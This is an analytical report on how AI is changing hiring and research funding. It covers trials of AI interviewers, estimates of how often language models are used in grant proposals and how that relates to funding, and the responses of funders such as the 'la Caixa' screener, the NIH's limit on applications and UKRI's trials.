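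In an interview, the employer can ask follow-up questions, and an applicant who didn't do the work described in the résumé will struggle to answer them. Meeting in person also confirms that the applicant exists. Fake applicants have become a concern for remote jobs. In January 2025, US prosecutors announced indictments over a scheme to place North Korean nationals in IT jobs. Of the hiring managers surveyed by Resume Genius, which sells résumé tools, 17% said they had encountered a deepfake in a video interview.

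Interviews take a lot of time, though. In Gem's data, employers hold an average of 35 or 36 interviews for each technical hire, which takes 26 hours of interviewers' time. Interviews are also hardest to attend for people who have a job, care for someone or live far away. In Greenhouse's American data, only three in 100 applications lead to an interview, so an able person with an unremarkable résumé is still likely to be rejected without one.

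Supervised tests provide more direct evidence of ability, and an employer can give everyone the same one. Supervision matters because some jobseekers use AI to cheat on assessments, according to SHRM. It requires a room and someone to watch, or software that monitors people at home. Tests favour people whose strengths are easy to test. Kohn calls technical tests a snapshot of someone's skills, and says some employers have switched to psychometric tests of more general abilities.

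Referrals and work history are harder to produce with a chatbot. Colleagues who recommend someone risk their own reputations. Checking a work history takes time, but the greater drawback of relying on referrals and work history is that it disadvantages people without contacts or experience. Employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation as letters lost their value, and the same shift in ordinary hiring would make it harder to get a first job. Interviewing every applicant would avoid this problem, but few employers could afford the staff to do it.

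### AI interviewers in the Philippines

Software can conduct interviews much more cheaply than people can. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested AI interviews with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines, paying about $280 to $435 a month, for large American and European companies. Of the 70,884 applications the firm received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. The firm randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the applicants choose in the other 13,396 cases.

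Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, from commuting and shift work to career goals. The voice agent turned the applicant's speech into text, used a language model to compose a reply and read it aloud. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a standard test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

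| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82% | 82% |

Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be working there a month later. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct worse interviews. The last row shows that people who started were equally likely to stay whether the AI or a human had interviewed them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that AI-interviewed workers who started were 6% more likely to stay, but that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started.

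The AI interviews were more thorough, covering an average of 6.8 topics compared with 5.5 for human recruiters, who more often ended an interview early. On a three-point scale, recruiters gave AI interviews an average score of 2.01 and their own 1.90, mostly because they gave AI interviews fewer of the lowest scores. The thoroughness of the AI interviews may explain the difference, but recruiters also knew who had conducted each interview and may have been more lenient with people they hadn't spoken to.

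There is little sign that the extra workers were worse than the rest, as they should have been if leniency were the whole explanation. Job starts rose by 0.99 percentage points and one-month retention by 0.80, which implies that about 81% of the extra workers stayed for at least a month, nearly the same share as among the rest. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also find no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

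Recruiters trusted the AI interviews somewhat less than their own. When deciding on offers, they gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test. They also took longer to decide. For successful applicants, the median time from first contact to an offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human interviewer. This delay outweighed the time saved by interviewing people sooner, so the whole process took 22 days with the AI instead of 19.

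The savings from AI interviews depend on wages and the price of the AI. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview $1.30 at the lowest price they consider, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At those prices, the employer saves $1.18 per interview and breaks even after about 8,500 interviews. At their highest AI price, $3.03, the employer never breaks even. Where a human interview costs $6.37, as it might in a high-wage country, an employer paying the lowest AI price breaks even after about 2,000 interviews. These figures exclude the time recruiters spend reviewing the interviews.

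When applicants could choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI interviewer, possibly mostly because they could talk to it immediately. Those who picked it had slightly lower test scores. Of the AI interviews with transcripts, 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical failures.

Zhao and Wei point out that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended. A more important limit is that the firm does little screening before the interview, so the trial compares two kinds of interviewer and can't show whether an employer who now sorts applicants by résumé would choose better by interviewing them.

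### Interviews compared with résumés

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied that question at micro1, a recruitment company whose software interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and reports on their skills. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the company. In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs and 1,108 completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided those who completed it between recruiters who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based score, and recruiters who also saw the AI's report. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had shortlisted them.

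Finalists chosen with the report passed the final interview 46% of the time, compared with 29% for those chosen from résumés alone. The estimated difference is 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34. In a second experiment, with 34,493 applications for one junior programming job, the AI interview became a regular stage of hiring. The difference was 20 points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 43. Both estimates are positive, but the true benefit could be small, and passing a final interview does not necessarily mean doing the job well.

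The report seems to help by checking applicants' claims about their skills. About 21% of applicants who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who scored 60 of the recorded interviews agreed with 96% of these judgements.

The AI interview report helped most in assessing people with little experience. The researchers used older data to predict who would pass the final interview. When one junior candidate had passed and another had failed, predictions based on conventional information ranked the two correctly 62% of the time. Adding the AI report raised this to 79%. For more senior roles, accuracy rose only from 78% to 86%. AI interviews could therefore help newcomers who are shut out when employers rely on work history.

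The burden falls on applicants, and about three-quarters of those invited never completed the interview. In the first experiment, those who completed it spent roughly 650 hours in total competing for four jobs. Five months later, 21% of those who had completed the interview and failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who hadn't completed it. This fits the idea that finishing the interview shows how seriously someone is looking for work, as writing a good letter once did.

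Other research suggests that recorded interviews can drive away good applicants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. Requiring applicants to record answers to set questions without an interviewer cut the share who continued their application by 45 percentage points, or 53%, and deterred many of the most qualified. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete these interviews. A live online interview with a person cut the share who continued by 17 points, but only 94 people were in that group.

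Avery and colleagues then had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same recordings. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had a job a year later and how senior it was. The share of women was over ten percentage points higher on the AI's shortlists than on the recruiters'. An employer might therefore gain from the AI's scoring but lose good candidates, especially women, by making them talk to a recording.

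Surveys can't show how much applicants mind AI interviews. Axios reports that 38% of American candidates had walked away from a job because it included one, but Fortune (2026) noted that a Greenhouse survey on the subject did not compare AI interviewers with human ones, who sometimes stop replying to applicants. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, 46% wanted the option of a human interviewer. Offering that option would be a cheap precaution, though it would bring back some of the cost the software was meant to remove.

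## Grant proposals drafted with language models

Employers can interview and test applicants, but research funders often decide mainly from the applicant's record and a written plan. The readers are usually experts, who want to know whether the idea is good and whether the applicant can carry it out.

### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

Funders rarely publish the proposals they reject, so it is hard to tell whether AI helps applicants win. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) addressed this by obtaining confidential submissions from two large American research universities. These included about 1,600 proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science, and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They also collected the agencies' public records of about 131,000 awards. All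 the projects had start dates from 2021 to 2025, and the researchers analysed only their abstracts.

Nobody had recorded which applicants used AI, so the researchers estimated it from vocabulary, using a method developed by Liang and colleagues. They had GPT-3.5 reduce a sample of abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to bullet points and then expand them to about their original length. This gave them a human version and an AI version of each abstract. They then counted how many sentences contained each word to see which words the model used more often than people did.

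Suppose a word appears in 1% of the human sentences and 5% of the rewritten ones. If it appears in 1.8% of the sentences in a new set of abstracts, the likely share of AI-modified sentences is 20%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. A single word is a poor guide, since it may come into fashion for other reasons, so the method combines many words. For each sentence x, it calculates P(x), the probability that a human sentence would contain the same listed words and none of the others, and Q(x), the same probability for a rewritten sentence. If α is the share of AI-modified sentences, the probability of finding sentence x is

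(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)

The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole set of sentences most probable.

This method works best on thousands of sentences at once, because errors then tend to cancel out. Unlike an AI-text detector, it doesn't have to classify each text as written by a person or a model. But to relate AI use to funding, Qian and colleagues also needed an estimate for each abstract, which has far fewer sentences. Random errors in those estimates would usually make links between AI use and other variables, such as funding, look weaker than they are.

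The method also depends on GPT-3.5's vocabulary, so it may miss text from newer models that use different words. It may also count people as AI users because they have picked up words common in chatbot text. Someone who asked a chatbot for research ideas but wrote the abstract alone would count as a non-user.

Estimated AI use was fairly flat until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. It was lower at the NIH than at the NSF. Abstracts from 2023 onwards fell into two groups. In one, almost no sentences showed signs of AI, and in the other, typically around 10 to 15% did.

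### Funding and publications at the NIH and NSF

The researchers tested whether AI use was associated with more conventional projects. They used a neural network that places scientific texts with similar content close together, and measured each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year. They then ranked the abstracts from 0 (most similar) to 100 (most distinctive). Among funded projects, abstracts at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked about 5 points lower at the NSF and 4 points lower at the NIH than those at the 25th percentile. In the confidential submissions, heavier AI use was also associated with less distinctive abstracts.

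A shift of 4 or 5 points is small for any one project, but it could narrow the range of funded research if many applicants move the same way. The ideas themselves may not have become more conventional, because language models favour typical phrasing, and a distance calculated from text can't fully separate a conventional idea from a conventional description of an unusual one. The title of Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence. A useful check would be whether the abstracts from 2021 moved closer to funded work when GPT-3.5 rewrote them, since the rewriting didn't change the projects.

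At the NIH, proposals with heavy AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than proposals with light use by the same investigator. Comparing proposals by the same investigator matters because heavy users of AI may have different chances of funding to begin with. For example, experienced investigators might write their own abstracts and win 30% of the time, while newer ones might rely heavily on AI but win only 20% of the time without it. If AI raised anyone's chances by 5 points, the newer investigators would win 25% of the time, and comparing the two groups would wrongly suggest that AI had hurt them. Comparing each investigator's proposals with and without AI would show the 5-point gain.

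Qian and colleagues compared NIH proposals by different investigators in the same field and year and found that heavy AI use was associated with an advantage of only about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance. The advantage became clear only when they compared proposals by the same investigator, which suggests that the heavier users were generally less successful applicants.

Even this comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the better results, because an investigator's later proposal may use more AI but also have better preliminary data and answer criticisms of an earlier attempt. The researchers adjusted for the general trend from year to year, but not for each investigator's progress.

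The result is also less certain than it looks. The final comparison has 5,632 observations, while the simplest has 1,783, apparently because a proposal with several investigators or fields appears several times in the final one. The statistical tests allow for one investigator appearing repeatedly but treat two investigators' copies of the same proposal as separate evidence.

Qian and colleagues found no significant link between AI use and funding at the NSF. But they had far fewer proposals from the NSF than from the NIH, so the estimate is imprecise. For the same difference in AI use as at the NIH, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse to 4 points better, which includes the NIH result. So these data can't show that AI helps at one agency and not at the other.

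The agencies differ more clearly in how many papers the funded projects produced. NIH projects with heavy AI use produced about 5% more papers than projects with light use by the same investigator, while NSF projects showed no such link. The samples are large enough that this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Heavy-use projects at both agencies showed no significant increase in papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year. But the projects started in 2023 or 2024, and the researchers counted citations only up to November 2025, so they would have missed any influence that took longer to appear.

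The extra papers don't necessarily mean extra research. Someone who uses AI to draft an abstract probably also uses it to write papers, and could publish faster without doing more experiments. The researchers similarly suggest that AI may speed up communication more than it speeds up the research itself.

Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that the gap between the NIH and the NSF persisted within biomedical research, so it isn't due only to the different subjects they fund. In it, Qian suggests that the NIH may care more about strong preliminary results, and that NSF projects may take longer to produce papers. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may reward incremental projects that look easy to carry out, and that AI helps applicants fit that template. If so, AI-assisted proposals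 may be winning partly because they are more conventional, which would be worse for science than if they were winning because they are clearer.

### Firms applying to Horizon Europe

Firms also compete for public research money, and many have less practice at writing proposals than universities do. In *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding*, a study from the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, Santoleri, Rentocchini and Lelli (2026) studied all the applications that firms made from 2021 to 2024 to Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research funding programme. By the end of 2024, about 40% of the abstracts contained AI-modified text. That figure counts abstracts with some AI text, so it isn't comparable with the share of sentences that Qian and colleagues estimated.

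AI use was more common among younger and less innovative firms, and in countries with lower incomes, less research spending and weaker English. SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing*, a summary of the study, adds that the main users were small and less productive firms. Writing a long proposal in English is likely to be hardest for these firms, so AI may be letting some of them compete for the first time.

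Proposals that relied heavily on AI got lower scores and were less likely to win funding, while partial use made little difference. But firms with weaker projects may have used AI more. To account for this, Santoleri and colleagues looked at proposals that firms had submitted more than once, and found no sign that switching to AI-assisted writing lowered the score. This is better evidence than the simple comparison, although firms may improve a rejected proposal in other ways when they rewrite it, which could hide a small harm from AI.

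These results seem to conflict with those from the NIH, where heavy AI use was associated with better odds, but much of the conflict disappears when we look at the same type of comparison in both studies. In both, AI use looks worse when different applicants are compared, because weaker applicants seem to use it more. It looks better when each investigator or proposal is compared with itself.

That leaves a gain at the NIH and no clear effect among firms. The results may differ because the comparisons hold different things constant. A resubmitted proposal describes largely the same project, so a change in its score mostly reflects a change in the writing, while two proposals by one investigator may describe quite different projects. If AI leads researchers to propose safer projects that reviewers like, the NIH comparison would include that benefit, but the comparison of resubmissions would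 not.

The applicants and funders also differ. Investigators at two large research universities may be better than small firms at correcting a chatbot's draft, much as experts in the Prolific experiment sometimes gained more from ChatGPT than bluffers did. Reviewers of company proposals may care less about how well the abstract fits an academic template. The NIH estimate is also uncertain, so the real gap between the two results could be small.

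### Rising scores for Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships

Neither study measures whether reviewers have become worse at choosing between proposals. The most discussed evidence on that comes from the Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, which the European Union awards to researchers with a PhD, usually to work abroad. Researchers submitted 10,360 proposals in 2024 and 17,066 in 2025. *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025* (Eekhout, 2026) lists how many proposals the programme evaluated and how many it funded each year.

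| Year of call | Proposals evaluated | Proposals funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8,247 | 1,156 | 14.0% |
| 2022 | 6,909 | 1,235 | 17.9% |
| 2023 | 7,918 | 1,249 | 15.8% |
| 2024 | 10,212 | 1,696 | 16.6% |
| 2025 | 16,836 | 1,610 | 9.6% |

Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* reports that the programme's success rate fell from 16.4% in 2024 to 9.6% in 2025. The first figure is a share of all submissions and the second a share of evaluated proposals, but this barely affects the comparison. Nearly all of the fall came from the growth in applications. If the programme had funded as many people in 2025 as in 2024, the rate would still have been only 10.1%.

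The programme grades proposals out of 100 and considers funding only those that score at least 70. Bulla and Mikula (2026) report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that about 5% of proposals fell below that threshold in 2025, compared with about 20% in previous years. They link this bunching of scores near the top to the spread of language models.

An influx of strong new applicants can't fully explain the change. About 2,040 proposals, or 20% of those evaluated, scored below the threshold of 70 in 2024, compared with about 840, or 5%, in 2025. If the same 2,040 weak proposals had come in again in 2025, and all of the roughly 6,600 additional proposals had scored above 70, about 12% of the total would still have fallen below the threshold. So either the usual applicants sent in proposals that reviewers liked better, or many of the weakest applicants stayed away, or reviewers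 became more generous.

*Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, an opinion piece by the political scientist Munger, notes that proposal scores followed a very steady trend from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025. AI could have caused the jump by making proposals look better. But ChatGPT came out in 2022, and firms applying to Horizon Europe were using AI widely by the end of 2024, so if AI raised scores in proportion to its use, they should have started rising earlier. Perhaps models didn't write well enough to impress expert reviewers until 2025.

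Another possible cause is a change in the evaluation. The European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026) mentions that evaluation reports changed format with the 2025 call and now include the experts' assessment of every aspect of each sub-criterion. Reviewers who assess a proposal point by point may score the same proposal differently from reviewers who write a general comment. However, Munger reports that the jump was largest in physics and smallest in the social sciences, and a format that applied to every panel wouldn't obviously have that effect. The Commission could test this explanation by having reviewers score some proposals from 2023 in the new format.

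Scores bunch most clearly near the top. The Commission gives a certificate called the Seal of Excellence to proposals that score at least 85 but miss out on funding. In 2025 it awarded 9,847 of them, according to ERA Portal Austria's *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026). Including the 1,610 winners, about 68% of all evaluated proposals scored 85 or more. For fellowships within Europe, the lowest winning score ranged from 95.0 in economics to 97.0 in mathematics and physics. The certificates therefore went to proposals within a range of roughly 12 points, and each point contained, on average, about 5% of all proposals. A disagreement of a point or two between reviewers can easily decide the outcome.

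Bulla and Mikula argue that funding decisions now resemble a lottery. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from high scores alone. If AI moved every score halfway to 100, so that an 80 became a 90 and a 90 became a 95, the ranking would stay the same. Compressing the scores makes funding more random only if reviewers' disagreements shrink less than the differences between proposals.

Suppose differences in quality contribute a variance of 100 to the scores and disagreements between reviewers contribute 25. Quality then explains 100/125, or 80%, of the variance. If AI halves the differences in quality and reviewers disagree as much as before, the variance from quality falls to 25 and quality explains only half of the total. If the disagreements also halve, quality still explains 80%. To find out which has happened, the programme could have two separate panels rank a sample of proposals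 and compare their agreement with that of past panels.

Some of the apparent randomness would exist even with perfect reviewers. If a fifth of proposals are excellent but funders can afford only a tenth, half of the excellent ones must fail. Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026) quotes a researcher whose proposal failed with a score of 90.7 and who blamed budget limits, not AI. AI and budget limits are probably both problems, but the lack of money is much easier to demonstrate.

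### Why funders receive more applications

Applications are rising well beyond this programme. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how science is run, summarises figures from 12 funders that work with the institute. Their applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies a rise of about 34% in the last year. The increase ranged from 14% for postdoctoral fellowships at the British Academy to 142% for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. If 57% is a simple average, the other 11 funders averaged about 49%, so the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships explain only part of the rise.

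Applications to the fellowship programme kept rising in 2026, by 26.7% to 21,627. The programme's original budget would have funded only about 7% of them. The Commission has since added more than €210 million over two years for the fellowships and for its doctoral networks, which train PhD students (European Commission, *Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions*, 2026). Applications for the doctoral networks rose by 20% (Times Higher Education, *MSCA reports 20 per cent jump in doctoral network applications*, 2026). Applications for the European Research Council's early-career grants rose by 60.4% in a year, to 7,710 (The Brussels Times, *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*, 2026).

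There is good theoretical reason to expect AI to increase applications. *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (Adda and Ottaviani, 2023) presents a model in which the time and effort of applying deter weaker candidates, because they are less likely to win. If a researcher values a grant at 100 and the time and effort of applying at 8, they should apply only if their chance of winning is above 8%. If AI reduces the 8 to 1, any chance above 1% is enough. Noisier evaluation would attract still more weak candidates, because they would be more likely to win by luck.

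If this explanation is right, most of the new applicants should be weaker than the old ones, and average scores should fall if reviewers can still recognise quality. But average scores for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose. AI may have both increased the number of weak proposals and raised their scores, or many of the new applicants in 2025 may have been strong researchers who applied for other reasons.

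Researchers had other reasons to apply in 2025. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* links the surge to cuts in US science funding, the US crackdown on immigration and the EU's campaign to attract researchers from abroad. The European Commission also attributes the increase to applicants from outside the EU, and its *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025) puts their share at about half.

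US-based researchers account for only a small part of the rise. Times Higher Education reports that the number applying for fellowships within Europe grew by 185% to 998. That is about 650 more than the year before, or about a tenth of the total increase of 6,706. Most applicants from outside the EU were therefore based in other countries, and they had access to chatbots too. An invitation to move to Europe and a tool for writing proposals in English could each have made the other more effective.

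Tighter national budgets could raise applications everywhere, because researchers who can't get money at home apply to more funders abroad. Falling success rates then push applications up further, since a typical researcher needs about six attempts to win one grant at a success rate of 16.6% and more than ten at 9.6%. Few people would have time to write so many proposals without AI, but AI lets them respond to worse odds by applying more often, which makes the odds worse for everyone. It is hard to say how much of the growth is due to AI and how much to budgets, because each increases the effect of the other.

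Denmark's science minister, Christina Egelund, told Science|Business that "possibly AI-generated applications" were overrunning the country's research foundations. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who analysed the figures from the 12 funders, are more cautious. They think AI has played a significant part, but write that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" how far it is responsible for the changes in volume and quality, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

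That caution seems right. AI has very probably contributed, because its use in proposals rose sharply over the same years and it removes much of the work of applying. But the British Academy's applicants could use the same chatbots, and their numbers grew by only 14% in three years, so easier writing alone evidently doesn't produce a large rise in applications. Funders could learn more by checking where the growth came from. Firms in countries with weaker English used AI more, so if AI is the main cause, applications should have grown fastest from those countries, including in programmes not advertised abroad.

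## How research funders now sort proposals

To handle the growth in applications, some funders now limit how many proposals a researcher can send, and some are testing early rejection by their own staff. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses language models to pick out weak proposals before expert review. Such screening is unusual. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook written with 13 funders, presents five case studies of AI in research funding and assessment, and only the one on "la Caixa" is about scoring proposals before review. Several national funders use AI only to match proposals with reviewers.

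### The "la Caixa" screener

The foundation's main health programme gives biomedical researchers in Spain and Portugal up to €1 million over three years. At least three outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 8, and committees then interview the best candidates. In *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the step that now comes before the expert scoring. They work for the foundation and its contractors, but their account is frank.

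The screener consists of three language models that classify text and are much smaller than those behind chatbots. The foundation trained them on the full texts of earlier proposals and the reviewers' scores, leaving out personal data. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of a Nature news report, says the training used successful applications, but it also included unsuccessful ones. For the 2023 round, proposals with scores below 5.54 formed the bottom class, those above 6.19 the top class, and the rest the middle. Each model predicts the class of a new proposal, and the screener flags the proposal only if all three predict the bottom class.

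Two people who have previously sat on the programme's selection committees then check each flagged proposal, knowing that the models have flagged it. They decide only whether there is a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, without carrying out a full review. If either of them has such a doubt, the proposal goes to the reviewers as usual.

| Round | Submitted | Flagged by all three models | Reinstated by the checkers | Rejected |
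|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 (16%) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 (13%) |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 (11%) |
| 2026 | 800 | Not published | Not published | 78 (10%) |

The official figures for the last two rounds come from the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025) and *Results of the Call* (2026). Only Briefly gives the numbers of proposals flagged and reinstated in 2025. In that round, the foundation sent 638 proposals to reviewers, interviewed 91 candidates and funded 34.

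The screener saves a modest amount of work. In 2025, rejecting 76 proposals spared the experts at least 228 full reviews, about a tenth of the total, but the checkers had to make 244 shorter assessments. Some checkers doubted that the screener was worthwhile for a programme of this size. The foundation replied that a quick check takes far less effort than a review, and that larger funders could gain more.

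### How often the screener is wrong

The checkers reinstated 38% of the flagged proposals in 2025, but this is not the models' error rate. One checker's doubt is enough to reinstate a proposal, and the foundation encourages checkers to reinstate when in doubt. If each checker independently had doubts about 21% of the flagged proposals, together they would reinstate about 38%.

The 34 grants also cannot show whether the foundation rejected any good proposals. Nobody fully reviews a proposal that the screener and the checkers reject, so mistaken rejections never appear in any statistics. The foundation can count weak proposals that get past the screener, because the reviewers give them low scores.

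Only in the 2022 trial did the models run in the background while every proposal went through normal review. One of the 86 proposals that the new process would have rejected won a grant. At the programme's usual success rate of about 5%, about four of 86 randomly chosen proposals would have won. If 2025 was similar, the foundation lost about one fundable project among the 76 it rejected. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single case, and the true number could be anything from almost none to about five.

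The trial provides better evidence that the models can recognise proposals reviewers will dislike. About 80 of the 546 proposals reached the interviews, so 116 chosen at random would have included about 17 of them. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues mention only one flagged proposal that reached the interviews.

The evidence for the human check is less encouraging. In the trial, the checkers reinstated 30 proposals, none of which reached an interview, and agreed to reject the flagged proposal that later won a grant. They also received 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and rejected one that went on to win. In 2023, they reinstated 35 proposals, one of which reached an interview but didn't get a grant. None of the 65 proposals reinstated across the two rounds won, whereas 65 chosen at random would have included three or four winners.

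The checkers worried that knowing about the flag made them less neutral. The foundation replies that a checker who didn't know would have to do a full review, which would defeat the purpose. It could still measure the errors by sending a random sample of rejected proposals to its ordinary reviewers without telling them. Twenty proposals a year would add only about 60 reviews to the roughly 1,900 it already commissions.

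### Unusual proposals and unlucky applicants

The models sort proposals only by their statistical similarity to earlier ones, without criteria of their own. Suppose past rounds included 50 proposals on unusual topics, of which reviewers rated 40 poor and 10 excellent. A model that can't analyze the science well enough to tell them apart will be most accurate if it puts all 50 in the bottom class. It will then be right 80% of the time but misclassify all 10 excellent proposals.

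Both winners that the checkers wanted to reject in 2022 differed a lot from the proposals the programme normally funds. The ordinary reviewers were also divided over the flagged one because of concerns that its impact would be too local. Human reviewers can be conventional too, and a model trained on their scores will copy that. The foundation warns its checkers that the screener may flag proposals for being too innovative, but the trial suggests the warning may not be enough.

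Retraining could make this worse. The foundation updates the models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect proposals rejected at this stage to count as examples of the bottom class, even though no reviewer has scored them. If the screener wrongly rejects an unusual proposal one year, training on that rejection may lead it to reject similar ones the next.

Chatbots may also make the screener less effective, since they tend to produce the conventional text it lets through. The share of proposals rejected fell from 16% in the trial to 10% in 2026, which is consistent with this. But the foundation also retrains the models, adjusts the thresholds and temporarily bars the leaders of low-scoring proposals, any of which could also explain the fall.

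In the published results for the 2025 and 2026 rounds, screening removed 11.5% of proposals led by women and 9.0% of those led by men. Chance could explain this difference, but it is less likely to explain the gap at the next step, where 11% of the women's remaining proposals and 15% of the men's reached interviews. This gap doesn't prove discrimination, because men and women may differ in field or seniority, and the foundation found no systematic bias when it studied earlier rounds. But if reviewers do favour men's proposals, the models could learn the same preference from topics and wording, even without applicants' names.

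Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argued that rejected applicants must be able to appeal. The "la Caixa" Foundation's rules for 2025 did not allow appeals, but let rejected applicants apply again the following year. Its *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) announced that people who led a rejected proposal, or headed a partner team in one, could not lead a proposal in the next round, and its *2027 Call* (2026) applies this bar. A researcher whom the screener wrongly rejects therefore now loses two chances instead of one. The same penalty applies to proposals that score below 5.5, but at least three experts have reviewed those in full.

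### The NIH limit on applications

The NIH limits how many proposals each person can submit, rather than rejecting proposals by algorithm. For applications due from 25 September 2025, a principal investigator, the researcher responsible for a project, can submit up to six a year (NIH, 2025). New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, including those with several principal investigators. Only training grants and conference grants are exempt. Ohio State University told its researchers that the limit would cover a full calendar year from January 2026. It was still in force that June, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

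The NIH had seen investigators use AI tools to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Its limit on applications per investigator prevents that, but the NIH says the limit affects few people, so it can't do much to reduce the total number of applications. If everyone who used to send one application a year now sends two, the total doubles and nobody reaches the limit.

The total has kept growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for January 2027, already above the record of 33,640 set in May 2026. At most meetings, NIH review committees therefore now discuss only 30 to 35% of applications, instead of about half. Three reviewers still write a critique of each application, and NIH can fund undiscussed applications from the middle third.

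Under the same policy, the NIH will not treat an application as the applicant's original idea if it is, or contains sections that are, "substantially developed by AI". Applicants can still use AI for limited aspects of an application. If the agency detects AI after making an award, it may start a misconduct inquiry, withhold future awards or end the grant.

The notice doesn't define "substantially", so an applicant who had a chatbot turn notes into a first draft can't be sure of having complied. The rule is also hard to enforce. The NIH says it will use detection technology, but such software can't show whose idea a project was. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Geraint Rees of University College London calls bans unenforceable and warns that detectors produce a huge number of false positives. The limit of six applications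 is easier to enforce because it only requires counting.

### Rules for reviewers and trials in Britain

The European Research Council (ERC, 2026) announced guidelines on 24 March that forbid reviewers to use AI to summarise a proposal, assess its scientific merit or draft an evaluation. Reviewers also can't upload any part of a proposal to an outside AI system, because that would disclose confidential ideas. They can use AI to polish the language of their reports or look up general information, as long as they share nothing from the proposal.

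These rules make a named expert responsible for each judgement, but they don't reduce the number of proposals, and the more proposals experts have to read, the more tempted they will be to break the rules. The rules also don't settle whether a funder should run its own models, as "la Caixa" does, because a system under the funder's control needn't disclose anything to outsiders, though the objection to delegating judgement would remain.

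UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, is trying several approaches at once. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that its applications have grown by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved. Together these figures imply that its success rate has fallen to less than a third of what it was. From October 2026, UKRI is introducing eight measures, several of which are trials, not settled rules:

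- limiting demand for the most popular competitions, in partnership with universities and other research organisations
- offering larger and longer grants for government priorities
- letting programme directors choose the method of assessment
- using interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards
- having applicants review one another's proposals, known as distributed peer review
- testing an initial sorting by staff, including desk rejection, which means rejection without full expert review
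- trying out a weighted score that balances excellence against a competition's strategic aims
- comparing AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made

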